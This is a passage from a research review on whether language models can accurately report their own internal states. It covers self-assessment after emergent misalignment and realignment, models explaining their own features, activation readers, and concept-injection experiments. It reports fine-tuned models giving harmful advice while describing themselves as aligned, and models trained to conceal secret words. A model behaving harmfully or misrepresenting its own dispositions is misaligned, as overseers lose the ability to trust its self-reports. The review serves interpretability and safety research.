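Some accurate reporters had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model may be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences accurately through a mechanism unrelated to its choices, as causal bypassing would produce. On this view, the similarity score measures grounding rather than accuracy, and the low scores correctly identify ungrounded reports. The low scores could also be measurement error, and the researchers say that a low score is not strong evidence against a report. One test would be to change the part of the adapter that drives a suspected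 confabulator's choices. If its choices changed but its reports did not, the suspicion would be correct.

The two mid-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, chose well, but their reports clearly correlated negatively with their choices, so they tended to report the reverse of their preferences. A model with no information about its random weights should score about zero. Some information about the weights therefore seems to have reached the reports with the wrong sign, which would make the reports inaccurate but still connected to what they describe. The 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern when training could change its later layers. The researchers speculate that training can produce an accurate representation in the early layers and a misleading one in the later layers, and that the smaller models have only the misleading one.

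The results also come from a very simple setting. The preferences are linear, with five weights per character, and the adapters are small additions to a model whose other parameters stay fixed. When the researchers repeated the training with Gemma 4, they again found accurate reports only in the larger of two models, and preferences in earlier layers when the reports were accurate. In each Gemma 4 run, the accuracy of the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed low, whereas in Qwen3 it had lagged behind them.

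### Models that become harmful and then recover

A more natural way to test whether a model's self-description follows its disposition is to plant the disposition and then remove it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did this with three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned some copies on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then realigned the same copies by training them further on correct answers or secure code.

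At each stage, they gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, had a language model score ten replies to each prompt, and kept the worst. They also asked the models whether they were harmful or harmless, in several formats and with no examples of their behaviour in the prompt. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The original models scored near zero.

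| Fine-tuned on | Measure | After misalignment | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Harmfulness of replies | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia | Self-assessment | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | Harmfulness of replies | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code | Self-assessment | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The self-assessments rose and fell with the behaviour, with a correlation of .79 across all 15 versions of the models. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that models can provide useful signals about their own safety. A model that had only stored "I am harmful" during the first round of training might have kept reporting it after the second, as in Morris and Plunkett's example.

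However, the second round of training could also have replaced the stored description, and the results for trivia suggest that something like this happened. After realignment, the models described themselves as nearly harmless, although their replies were still much more harmful than the original models'. The full-sized GPT-4.1 recovered almost completely, and its harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, but in the two smaller models the self-assessments improved more than the behaviour did. The scoring may explain part of this gap, since the researchers kept only each model's worst replies but averaged its self-assessments. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned in the same way they learned to misbehave, without examining themselves.

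A later study shows that a model's description of itself does not always reflect even the first change. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples, then asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the misaligned system in 96–100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time, yet in ten attempts at each test question, they gave at least one harmful reply to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively.

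The same division appeared when the researchers showed the models one of their own replies beside an alternative and asked which they would be more likely to write. The model trained on insecure code picked its own reply 97% of the time when that reply was harmless, but only 14% when it was harmful. The model trained on financial advice picked its own reply 99% of the time when that reply was harmful, and tended to pick the alternative when its own was harmless. Each model seems to pick whichever reply fits its picture of the kind of assistant it is, rather than recognize its own writing.

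This could also explain why some models described themselves correctly. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues would suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice leads a model to play a malicious assistant. If so, the model will give harmful advice and also call itself harmful, because such a character would do both. It doesn't need any access to its own workings. Weckauff and colleagues found preliminary evidence that harmful behaviour and self-assessment are separate inside the network. In every model, the activation directions that tracked them were nearly at right angles, so a change in one need not affect the other.

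They also changed a model's description of itself with almost no effect on its behaviour. They fine-tuned the model first on 600 examples in which an assistant claimed to be conscious, then on harmful advice. Compared with models trained on the harmful advice alone, it rated itself as more misaligned but gave harmful replies at almost exactly the same rate.

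## Descriptions of internal features and of the effects of interventions

To score claims about a network's workings, such as Haiku's claim to have carried the 1, or to train a model to make better ones, researchers need reference answers from tools that examine the network's internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used three procedures to produce such answers in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. (The first author also wrote *Introspective Interpretability*.) They fine-tuned models to describe what a feature responds to and to predict what happens when researchers replace an activation or remove a hint from the prompt. They also trained other models to explain the same target model. They hypothesized that the target, once trained, would explain its own computations more accurately than the other models would.

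### How a description of a feature gets a score

The main target was Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder for this model gives each layer a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 32 for each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation. Each feature is a direction $v$, and its strength on a given word is the inner product of that direction with the activation $h$ at that word:

$$a = \langle h, v \rangle$$

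Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in a sparse autoencoder's training requires its features to make sense to people. The features therefore need labels. Li and colleagues used labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects them, as reference answers.

They also used a simulator score, which needs no reference answer. A separate language model, the simulator, reads a description of a feature and a text, and estimates how strong the feature will be on each word. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the real strengths. Suppose a feature responds to city names, and the text is "we'll go visit NYC". Most of the numbers below are invented.

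| | we'll | go | visit | NYC | Correlation with real strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real strength | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | |
| Estimate from "city names" | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Estimate from "verbs of motion" | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.49 |

A high score means that the description predicts where the feature is active. The description could still be wrong about what activates the feature. If it names something that usually appears alongside the real trigger, it will also predict well until the test includes texts where the two appear separately.

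### One feature from start to finish

One feature in the test set is active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Inside the target model, it is a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the explainer, on other features and their labels. They then inserted this feature's list into the explainer's prompt, where the numbers representing a word would normally go, and asked what the feature means. The explainer wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts".

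GPT-4.1-mini then compared the answer with the Neuronpedia label, which was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The two have nothing in common, so the explainer scored zero, although its description was right and the label was wrong.

Li and colleagues found other cases like this when they went through 100 descriptions that had scored zero. They blamed poor labels for about 44% of the zeros and the judge for 11%. Another 18% concerned features that are active too rarely to describe well, and only about 27% were plain failures by the explainer. On held-out features, the explainer's descriptions also had a higher average simulator score than the reference labels, 45.1 against 43.3, where 100 would be a perfect correlation. A model can outperform the labels it was trained on if their errors are random, because it learns what the labels have in common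 and not the individual errors. But correlations of about 0.45 are modest, and both the explainer's descriptions and the reference labels leave much of a feature's activity unexplained.

### Which model explains Llama best

The researchers tested the explainers on 1,550 features held back from training. They also tested them on two kinds of vector not used in training: full activations from ordinary web text, and the difference between the activations for two nearly identical sentences. The table gives simulator scores.

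| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Held-out features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
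| Label of the most similar training feature (better of two versions) | 33.7 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama needs a projection, a learned conversion between vectors, because its activations are twice as long as the target's. When the researchers first trained this projection to line up the two models' activations on the same text, instead of starting it from random values, the score on full activations nearly tripled.

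Qwen came fairly close to Llama on held-out features but fell far behind on full activations. It had apparently learned to translate only the kind of vector it was trained on. Even an untrained Llama read its own full activations better than a trained Qwen did. Some of Qwen's deficit may come from its conversion, which also started from random values. Nobody tested Qwen with an aligned conversion, so the table probably overstates how poorly an outside model must do.

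The second row is the most informative. Llama-3-8B, a different model with the same design and very similar training, explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself. It is a near twin in Song, Mahowald and Hu's terms. Its activations were 97% similar to the target's by one measure, against 85% for the chat version and 0.1% for Qwen, and explainers generally did better the closer their activations were to the target's. When the researchers made Gemma-2-9B the target, its chat version explained it much better than it explained itself (57% against 43% by the judge's scores), while Llama reached 34%. The results therefore support an advantage for closely related models, as Li and colleagues also conclude, but not an advantage specific to a model explaining itself.

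The advantage was greatest when training data were scarce. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the full set, Llama reached 71% of its final performance, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, which was lower. With that much training data, Llama did about as well as looking up the most similar feature in a set with over a hundred times as many labels. Li and colleagues speculate that so little training is enough because the model reuses existing circuits for putting activations into words.

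### Predicting the effect of a replaced activation

The second task used activation patching on pairs of prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", each followed by a list of possible answers. The researchers replaced the activation at one word across a block of eight or nine layers at once. The explainer received the Paris prompt, the replacement vector, and the patched layers and word, and had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would be.

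The answer key is the target's actual output, so noisy labels are not a problem here. In the table, a prediction is fully right if both parts are correct. The last column is an F1 score out of 100 for the first part alone, averaged over changed and unchanged cases.

| Target | Explainer | Fully right | Changed or not (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, vector withheld | 59.9% | 76.5 |
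| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, vector withheld | 45.2% | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 75.1 |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, but without training both were fully correct at most 5% of the time. However, the explainers scored only about four points lower without the vector, even though they then had no information about whether it came from a sentence about Rome or one about Cairo. Even without the vector, each model made more fully correct predictions about itself than the other model did with it.

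Part of the explanation is that the location of the replacement is a good guide to whether the answer changes. Replacing the last word of the subject ("Paris") in the first eight layers nearly always changed Llama's answer, while replacing it in the last eight usually did not. A simple rule could use only the block of layers and the kind of word (subject, relation, correct option or other option), and predict whichever outcome was more common in training for that combination. On the counts that Li and colleagues publish for Llama, this rule would have an F1 score of about 74. Llama scored the same without the vector, and only three or four points higher with it.

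Both models were told where the replacement was made, so that information cannot explain why each beat the other. A likelier reason is that the explainer also has to name the target's answer, which is its ordinary answer to the question when the replacement changes nothing. A copy of the target can find that answer by answering the question itself. If this is the reason, most of the advantage in this task is the one Binder and colleagues had already found, that a model is good at predicting its own next word, and it would not show that the model knows how its layers work.

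Li has since described this as a general problem. Anyone can see that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", so a model can correctly report which words influenced it without introspecting. Testers therefore have to look for inputs where the obvious guess is wrong.

### Predicting the effect of removing a hint

For the third task, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice exam questions, as in the studies of hints in written reasoning. The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. The targets were Qwen3-8B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

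| Target | Llama's predictions fully right | Qwen's predictions fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen | 14.6% | 62.7% |

Qwen predicted Llama much better than Llama predicted itself. This contradicts the hypothesis as Li and colleagues stated it. They point out that each model still explained itself better than it explained the other, and conclude that an explainer's greater capability can outweigh privileged access.

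That comparison is weaker because it holds the explainer fixed and varies the target, and one target may be easier to predict than the other. Without a hint, a model that is good at exams will usually give the correct answer, which another model that is good at exams can work out too. Qwen's 62.7% may therefore reflect its exam performance more than its self-knowledge. The results for predicting Llama don't resolve this. Llama predicted its own answer correctly 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Llama and Qwen were about equally good at predicting whether Llama's answer would change.

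The training did improve Qwen's predictions of whether removing the hint would change its answer, raising its score from 53 to 73. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 0.4% of cases, although its answer changed in about two-thirds of them.

### Is it introspection if a twin can do it?

In all three tasks, the researchers fine-tuned only the explainer and left the target unchanged, so once training starts, the explainer is not quite the network it describes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but argue that it is more useful because people want explanations of the model they already have. The researchers did not ask the explainer about its own behaviour, which training may have changed.

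The set-up also makes grounding easy to achieve. The description of a feature depends on the feature because the researchers include the feature's vector in the prompt. It would be harder for a model to detect a feature during its own processing and then describe it.

Singh and colleagues attribute the target's advantage over other models to architecture rather than introspection, because only the other models have to learn to translate the target's representations. This explanation fits the data well. Aligning the larger Llama's vectors with the target's recovered much of the lost performance, and the predecessor, which hardly needed a translation, showed no loss in performance.

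Li agrees about the cause but argues that the advantage is useful. A model that can explain itself without learning a translation needs fewer labelled examples, which are expensive. An outside explainer also receives only the vectors that researchers give it, while the model has access to its whole computation. Li places methods on a scale from "extrospective", such as sparse autoencoders, to fully introspective, with explainers that share the target's design or starting parameters in between. For interpretability, the best method is the one that gives the most accurate explanations for a given amount of training, whatever the reason for its advantage.

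These results make a convincing case for using copies of the target model to interpret it. The case for asking the model itself is less convincing, because the predecessor did equally well and Gemma's chat version did better than Gemma. The experiments made almost no use of the one advantage only the model could have, access to its whole computation, because the explainer of a feature received a single vector, exactly as an outsider did.

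Part of the disagreement arises because the hypothesis has two versions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability, states it as the claim that a model interpreting itself can access internal variables that observers cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. The other version is that a model explains itself better than any other model can. A near twin that reads the target's activations is a counterexample to the second version but not to the first, which concerns only what observers can recover from behaviour.

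### Readers that turn activations into text

Several other methods use a language model to interpret activations. The simplest, SelfIE and Patchscopes, require no training. Researchers insert an activation into a prompt such as "What is the meaning of the word …?" and let the model complete the answer. The last row of the table of feature scores comes from SelfIE. LatentQA trains the model to answer questions about activations.

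Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on about a million examples, with questions about the instructions a model had received, simple classifications, and the words before or after a given activation. They then tested the readers on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. One of these models gave hints about a word but never said it. The reader had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Its answers were often wrong, and it had not been trained to express doubt.

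A reader may also get the right answer without learning anything about the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether a model can pass the usual tests without activations. In one example, a reader has to name the currency of the United States from the activations of a model that has just read the country's name. With Llama as both target and reader, a LatentQA reader averaged 64% correct over six such tasks, and Llama also averaged 64% when it was given the text instead. The researchers could reconstruct much of the original text from the activations, so a reader might recover the text and then answer from its own knowledge. When the target and the reader had different knowledge, the reader often answered from its own.

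To avoid this problem, a test has to use facts that are in the target's parameters but not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the tastes of 100 invented people, gave them a prompt containing only a name, and asked the reader for facts such as the person's favourite food. Readers of three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without training. A reader of Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These answers contain some information about the target, though not much.

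The successors of 2026 learn without labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the target. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few lines of English. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those lines alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

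$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activations}}{\text{average squared distance of activations from their mean}}$$

The pairs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to Opus's activation. The couplet then ended with the new rhyme about half the time. The text had therefore described something that influenced what Opus wrote.

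The verbalizers also made many false statements about the target's input text, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Šekrst and Geld explain why a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true. Suppose a verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second, which is the one a safety researcher would care about, could be false without lowering the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the trend was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text, not about what the model was thinking. They advise users to look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

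Later work suggests that the verbalizers do more than repeat the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers, without retraining them, to models fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations for the same text differed between versions of the same base model, and the secret word appeared at 14% to 27% of positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, likewise found that a verbalizer keeps working on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, although the reconstructions became noticeably worse for the largest model.

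None of this output is a self-description in the sense that matters for self-consistency, because the reader is usually a separately trained copy and the target never answers a question. In the models with secrets, for example, the reader names a word that the target was trained not to say. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model that nobody had trained to hide anything. When asked about attributes such as the native language of an essay's writer, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from a verbalizer's descriptions of a few of its activations than from the essay itself, under almost all of 32 wordings. Activations can evidently contain information that a model fails to report when asked directly.

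SelfIE comes closest to self-description because the same unmodified network produces both the activation and the answer. But the model receives the activation as a strange word to define, with no indication that it came from the model's own processing. Li and colleagues suggest a stricter version of their own method, in which one model is both explainer and target throughout training. The model would then be describing itself, but the correct answers would change as it learned.

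### What remains untested about parameters

Li's definition of self-consistency also covers a model's parameters, but there is very little evidence about these. The three tasks concern features, activations and words in the prompt. None requires a model to describe what a particular set of weights does or which components make up a circuit. The experiments on invented people and secret words involve knowledge stored in parameters, but the reader has access to it only through the activations it produces on a given text. In the closest direct attempts, researchers train models to report how a small change to their weights has affected their behaviour. Li suspects that ordinary training will not teach a model to locate its own circuits, because it doesn't require the model to do so.

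## Reports on internal states that researchers have altered

When Li and colleagues asked a model to explain a feature, they put the feature's vector in its prompt. Concept injection is a harder test, in which researchers alter a model's activations while it reads and writes, leave the text unchanged, and ask whether it notices anything. They know the right answer because they made the change, and the model can't get it from the prompt.

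### Adding a concept to a running model

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* introduced the method in October 2025. Suppose the concept is bread. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a vector for whatever is particular to bread. Lindsey then added a multiple of this vector to the same layer's activations while the model worked on a different prompt. If $a(c)$ is the activation for concept $c$, $\bar{a}$ the average for other words, $h$ the model's ordinary activation and $\alpha$ the strength of the injection, then

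$$v_c = a(c) - \bar{a}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

In the new prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the reply. On control trials, Lindsey asked the same question without injecting anything.

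To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the thought before naming the concept, because a model that has already written an odd word can notice it by reading its own output. In one failure, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then noticed that something was wrong.

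Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Other Claude models succeeded less often. The released models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, but some versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse less raised many false alarms. Models with only pre-training were no more likely to identify an injection than to raise a false alarm.

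Opus had no false alarms in 100 trials, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. That probably makes it at least six times as likely to report an injected thought when there is one as when there isn't. Its report is therefore much better evidence than Haiku's account of carrying the 1. A denial from Opus is only weak evidence that nothing was injected, because Opus usually misses the injection.

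Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the vector might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. However, injecting it during unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no" produced no extra "yes" answers. The second was that the vector might make the model more likely to talk about bread, with "yes" as the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that allowed the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

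These results are good evidence that some of the reports are grounded, since changing the activations changed the report without going through the model's own text. But the evidence covers only the detection of an injected concept and, at most, its name. When Lindsey injected "dust", Opus 4.1's output also described the concept as feeling "artificially prominent". The experiment cannot test such details, which may have come from the prompt's mention of injected thoughts.

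### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

In March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*). The ranges in the table show how much their results varied with the layer where they injected the concept. Their percentages exclude garbled and irrelevant replies.

| Model | Reports an injection | Reports it and names the concept | False alarms |
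|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4 (best layer) | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4–54% | 1–14% | 0 in 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32% | 1–13% | 0 in 50 |

The open models often reported an injection without naming the right concept. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%, and "dog" ranked high for both. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were still more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. When asked to "name a word" with no injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, so the guess seems to be a default. Llama does not have this default, and Lederman and Mahowald don't know why it guesses "apple" too.

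They conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the models register that something has happened but not what. One of their arguments is that wrong guesses are unrelated to the injected concept. Their grading method weakens this argument, because they told the model that graded the replies to count any related concept as correct. A guess of "weather" for "lightning" would have counted as right, so the wrong guesses were bound to be unrelated. Better evidence is that even with this generous grading, neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of replies at any layer.

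Three further experiments separate detection from identification. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". This raised correct identification more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, identification rose by up to 18 percentage points and detection by up to 11. Replacing the word caused no false alarms on control trials, so the models weren't simply reacting to the odd text.

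Next, the researchers stopped the injection just before Qwen began its reply. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it named the right concept much less often when they had injected it into the middle or later layers. They also measured how far into its reply Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and correct ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer. Qwen may therefore name the right concept because the continuing injection eventually makes it produce the word, much as stimulation could make a model finish "I am thinking about" with "love".

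A single answer can mix access to an internal state with confabulation. Suppose researchers inject the concept "algorithms" and the model replies that it detects an injected thought about an apple. The model is right that a thought was injected, and the injection caused it to say so, but "apple" is a guess presented as an observation. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has affected them and then invent a plausible cause. A tester who gives the whole answer one score will either miss the detection or credit the model with knowledge it lacks.

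### Do the models just say "yes" more often?

Lederman and Mahowald found, as Lindsey had, that injection rarely made models answer "yes" to plain questions such as whether Australia is larger than Asia. In one exception, Qwen answered "yes" to "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" 23% of the time under injection.

Qwen affirmed more false claims when the control questions were closer to the original question. The researchers told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half the trials. Under one of the injections that worked best for detection, Qwen claimed to feel hands 29% of the time and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the detection rates for the same layers, so a greater willingness to affirm strange claims explains only part of the detection rates. The raw rates still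 overstate how well Qwen detects injections.

In another control, Qwen and Llama read a transcript and judged whether a different model had received an injection. They had no evidence about that model, yet at many injection layers they said "yes" about as often as when asked about themselves. At other layers, they said "yes" much more often about themselves, which Lederman and Mahowald at first took as a sign of direct access to internal states. They withdrew the claim after finding that long prompts about the model itself also produced few detections. The transcript had made the third-person prompt longer, and the length seems to have caused much of the gap.

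In small models, a bias towards answering "yes" may fully explain the apparent detection of injected thoughts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured how far an injection shifted a model towards "yes" when it was asked about an injected thought, and found the same shift on a control question, so a "yes" from such a model is not evidence that it detected the injection.

### Altered or merely unusual?

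Singh and colleagues raised a different objection in May 2026. They accept that models can detect injections but question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial was either normal or injected, and two possible reports were true on exactly the same trials.

| Trial | "My activations were altered" | "Something is unusual" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | False | False |
| Injected | True | True |
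| Suggestive prompt | False | True |

Unlike the first two rows, the third can show which of the two a model is reporting, so Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and opened the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi". A model that detects tampering with its activations should not report an injection on these trials.

When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but both also classed suggestive prompts as injections. Gemma 3 27B was far more sensitive to the text of the prompt than to an injection, reporting an injection on none of the normal trials, 11% of the injected trials and 49% of the trials with a suggestive prompt.

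Singh and colleagues then added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers under one of two wordings.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Used a suggestive prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After a real injection, Llama named the prompt as the cause almost as often as it named the injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that its reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. In the table, Llama answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after a suggestive prompt, which hints at a more specific sensitivity. But the rates varied widely between concepts, and Llama performed near chance under the other wording.

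The last row is hard to interpret. The suggestive lines were visible in the prompt, yet Llama answered "nothing" more than half the time. It may have misunderstood the options, in which case its errors are weak evidence about its access to its activations. The layer may also matter. Llama best detected injections at layer 2 of 80, where the activations are still close to the words of the prompt, whereas Opus 4.1 best detected them two-thirds of the way through. A model might well confuse a change so early in its processing with a change to the text.

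Singh and colleagues leave open the possibility that models can introspect. They note that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where those states came from, and that training could probably teach a model to tell normal trials from injected ones without giving it second-order representations. They conclude that success on both kinds of trial isn't enough to establish introspection in the strong sense.

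### The components behind a report

Examining a network's internal activity can show whether intermediate steps link the injection to the answer. According to Zou and colleagues' summary, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a two-stage process in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Some features, the "evidence carriers", respond to the injection and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise produce the default answer "no". On this account, a model says "yes" when something suppresses its usual denial. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that even when their models denied an injection, the middle layers favoured "yes" much more than on control trials, and the later layers suppressed this tendency.

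Macar and colleagues also describe an argument that the detection part of the task is the strongest existing test against causal bypassing, because a vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

In September 2026, Zou and colleagues replaced the open question with one that could be scored without a judge. They showed the model ten numbered words and added a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the number of that word or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer the answer from text it had already written. They then searched for the attention heads responsible for the model's answers. Attention heads are the components that move information between word positions.

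Researchers found about 30 "gate heads" in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that affect which position it reports. They tested the gate heads by using activation patching to reset the heads' outputs to the values from a run without an injection.

| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection | "None" after an injection | "None" after an injection, gate heads reset |
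|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 38% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% | 25% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 24% | 81% |

When the researchers reset the gate heads but left the injection in place, the models answered "none" almost as often as they did without an injection. Giving the router heads information about the position did not fully restore the reports. In another test, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models then named the router heads' word in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3–5%.

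The researchers could interrupt the path from the injection to the report at a known place, which is stronger evidence of grounding than a change in the answer alone. The result also shows that the injection doesn't translate directly into a position label, which is relevant to Lindsey's fourth condition. It doesn't show that any attention head represents the altered state as the model's own, and a detector with an on-off switch would give the same results.

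Zou and colleagues also tested whether the models respond to any large disturbance. They injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, and the models reported a position about as often as with no injection. They take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector. However, the comparison favours their conclusion, because they chose the 300 concepts that the models located best out of a large vocabulary, but did not select the random vectors in this way. The models also located many ordinary concepts poorly. Lindsey had found that Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were much stronger than a concept vector needed to be.

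The two results can be reconciled with Lederman and Mahowald's. A detector could respond more to some directions than others without passing on any information about which direction it detected. Zou and colleagues' task doesn't test this, because the models never had to name the concept. The gate heads seem to be selective. For concepts that the models located well, the changes that reached these heads were only slightly larger than for other concepts, but they were a much closer match for what the heads respond to.

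### Reports on activations that nobody altered

Researchers can also ask a model about activations that arise naturally. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her. They picked a direction in the model's activations and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to where the model's activations for that sentence lay along it. They then showed the model labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

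Singh and colleagues tested whether the sentences alone were enough to predict the labels. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each word before the network's layers process it. For labels based on the main direction of variation in the activations, the classifiers matched or beat the model at every number of examples they tried. An outsider could therefore work out these labels from the sentences alone.

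Singh and colleagues also made labels that had little to do with the meaning of the sentences. They shuffled a set of moral judgements, used the shuffled set to find a direction in the model's activations, and labelled the sentences by that direction. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label, which suggests that it had been relying on meaning. The result is weaker evidence that the model lacks access to its activations, because even a system with some access might be unable to learn an arbitrary direction from examples.

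They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), which gave models a false statement, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and measured how strongly the true and false answers were present in the activations. The models had to predict whether each strength was low, medium or high. For the true answer, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only two of the names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50% and 57%. The classifiers had far more training examples than the models, so they weren't necessarily better at the task, but their results show that it can be done without access to the activations.

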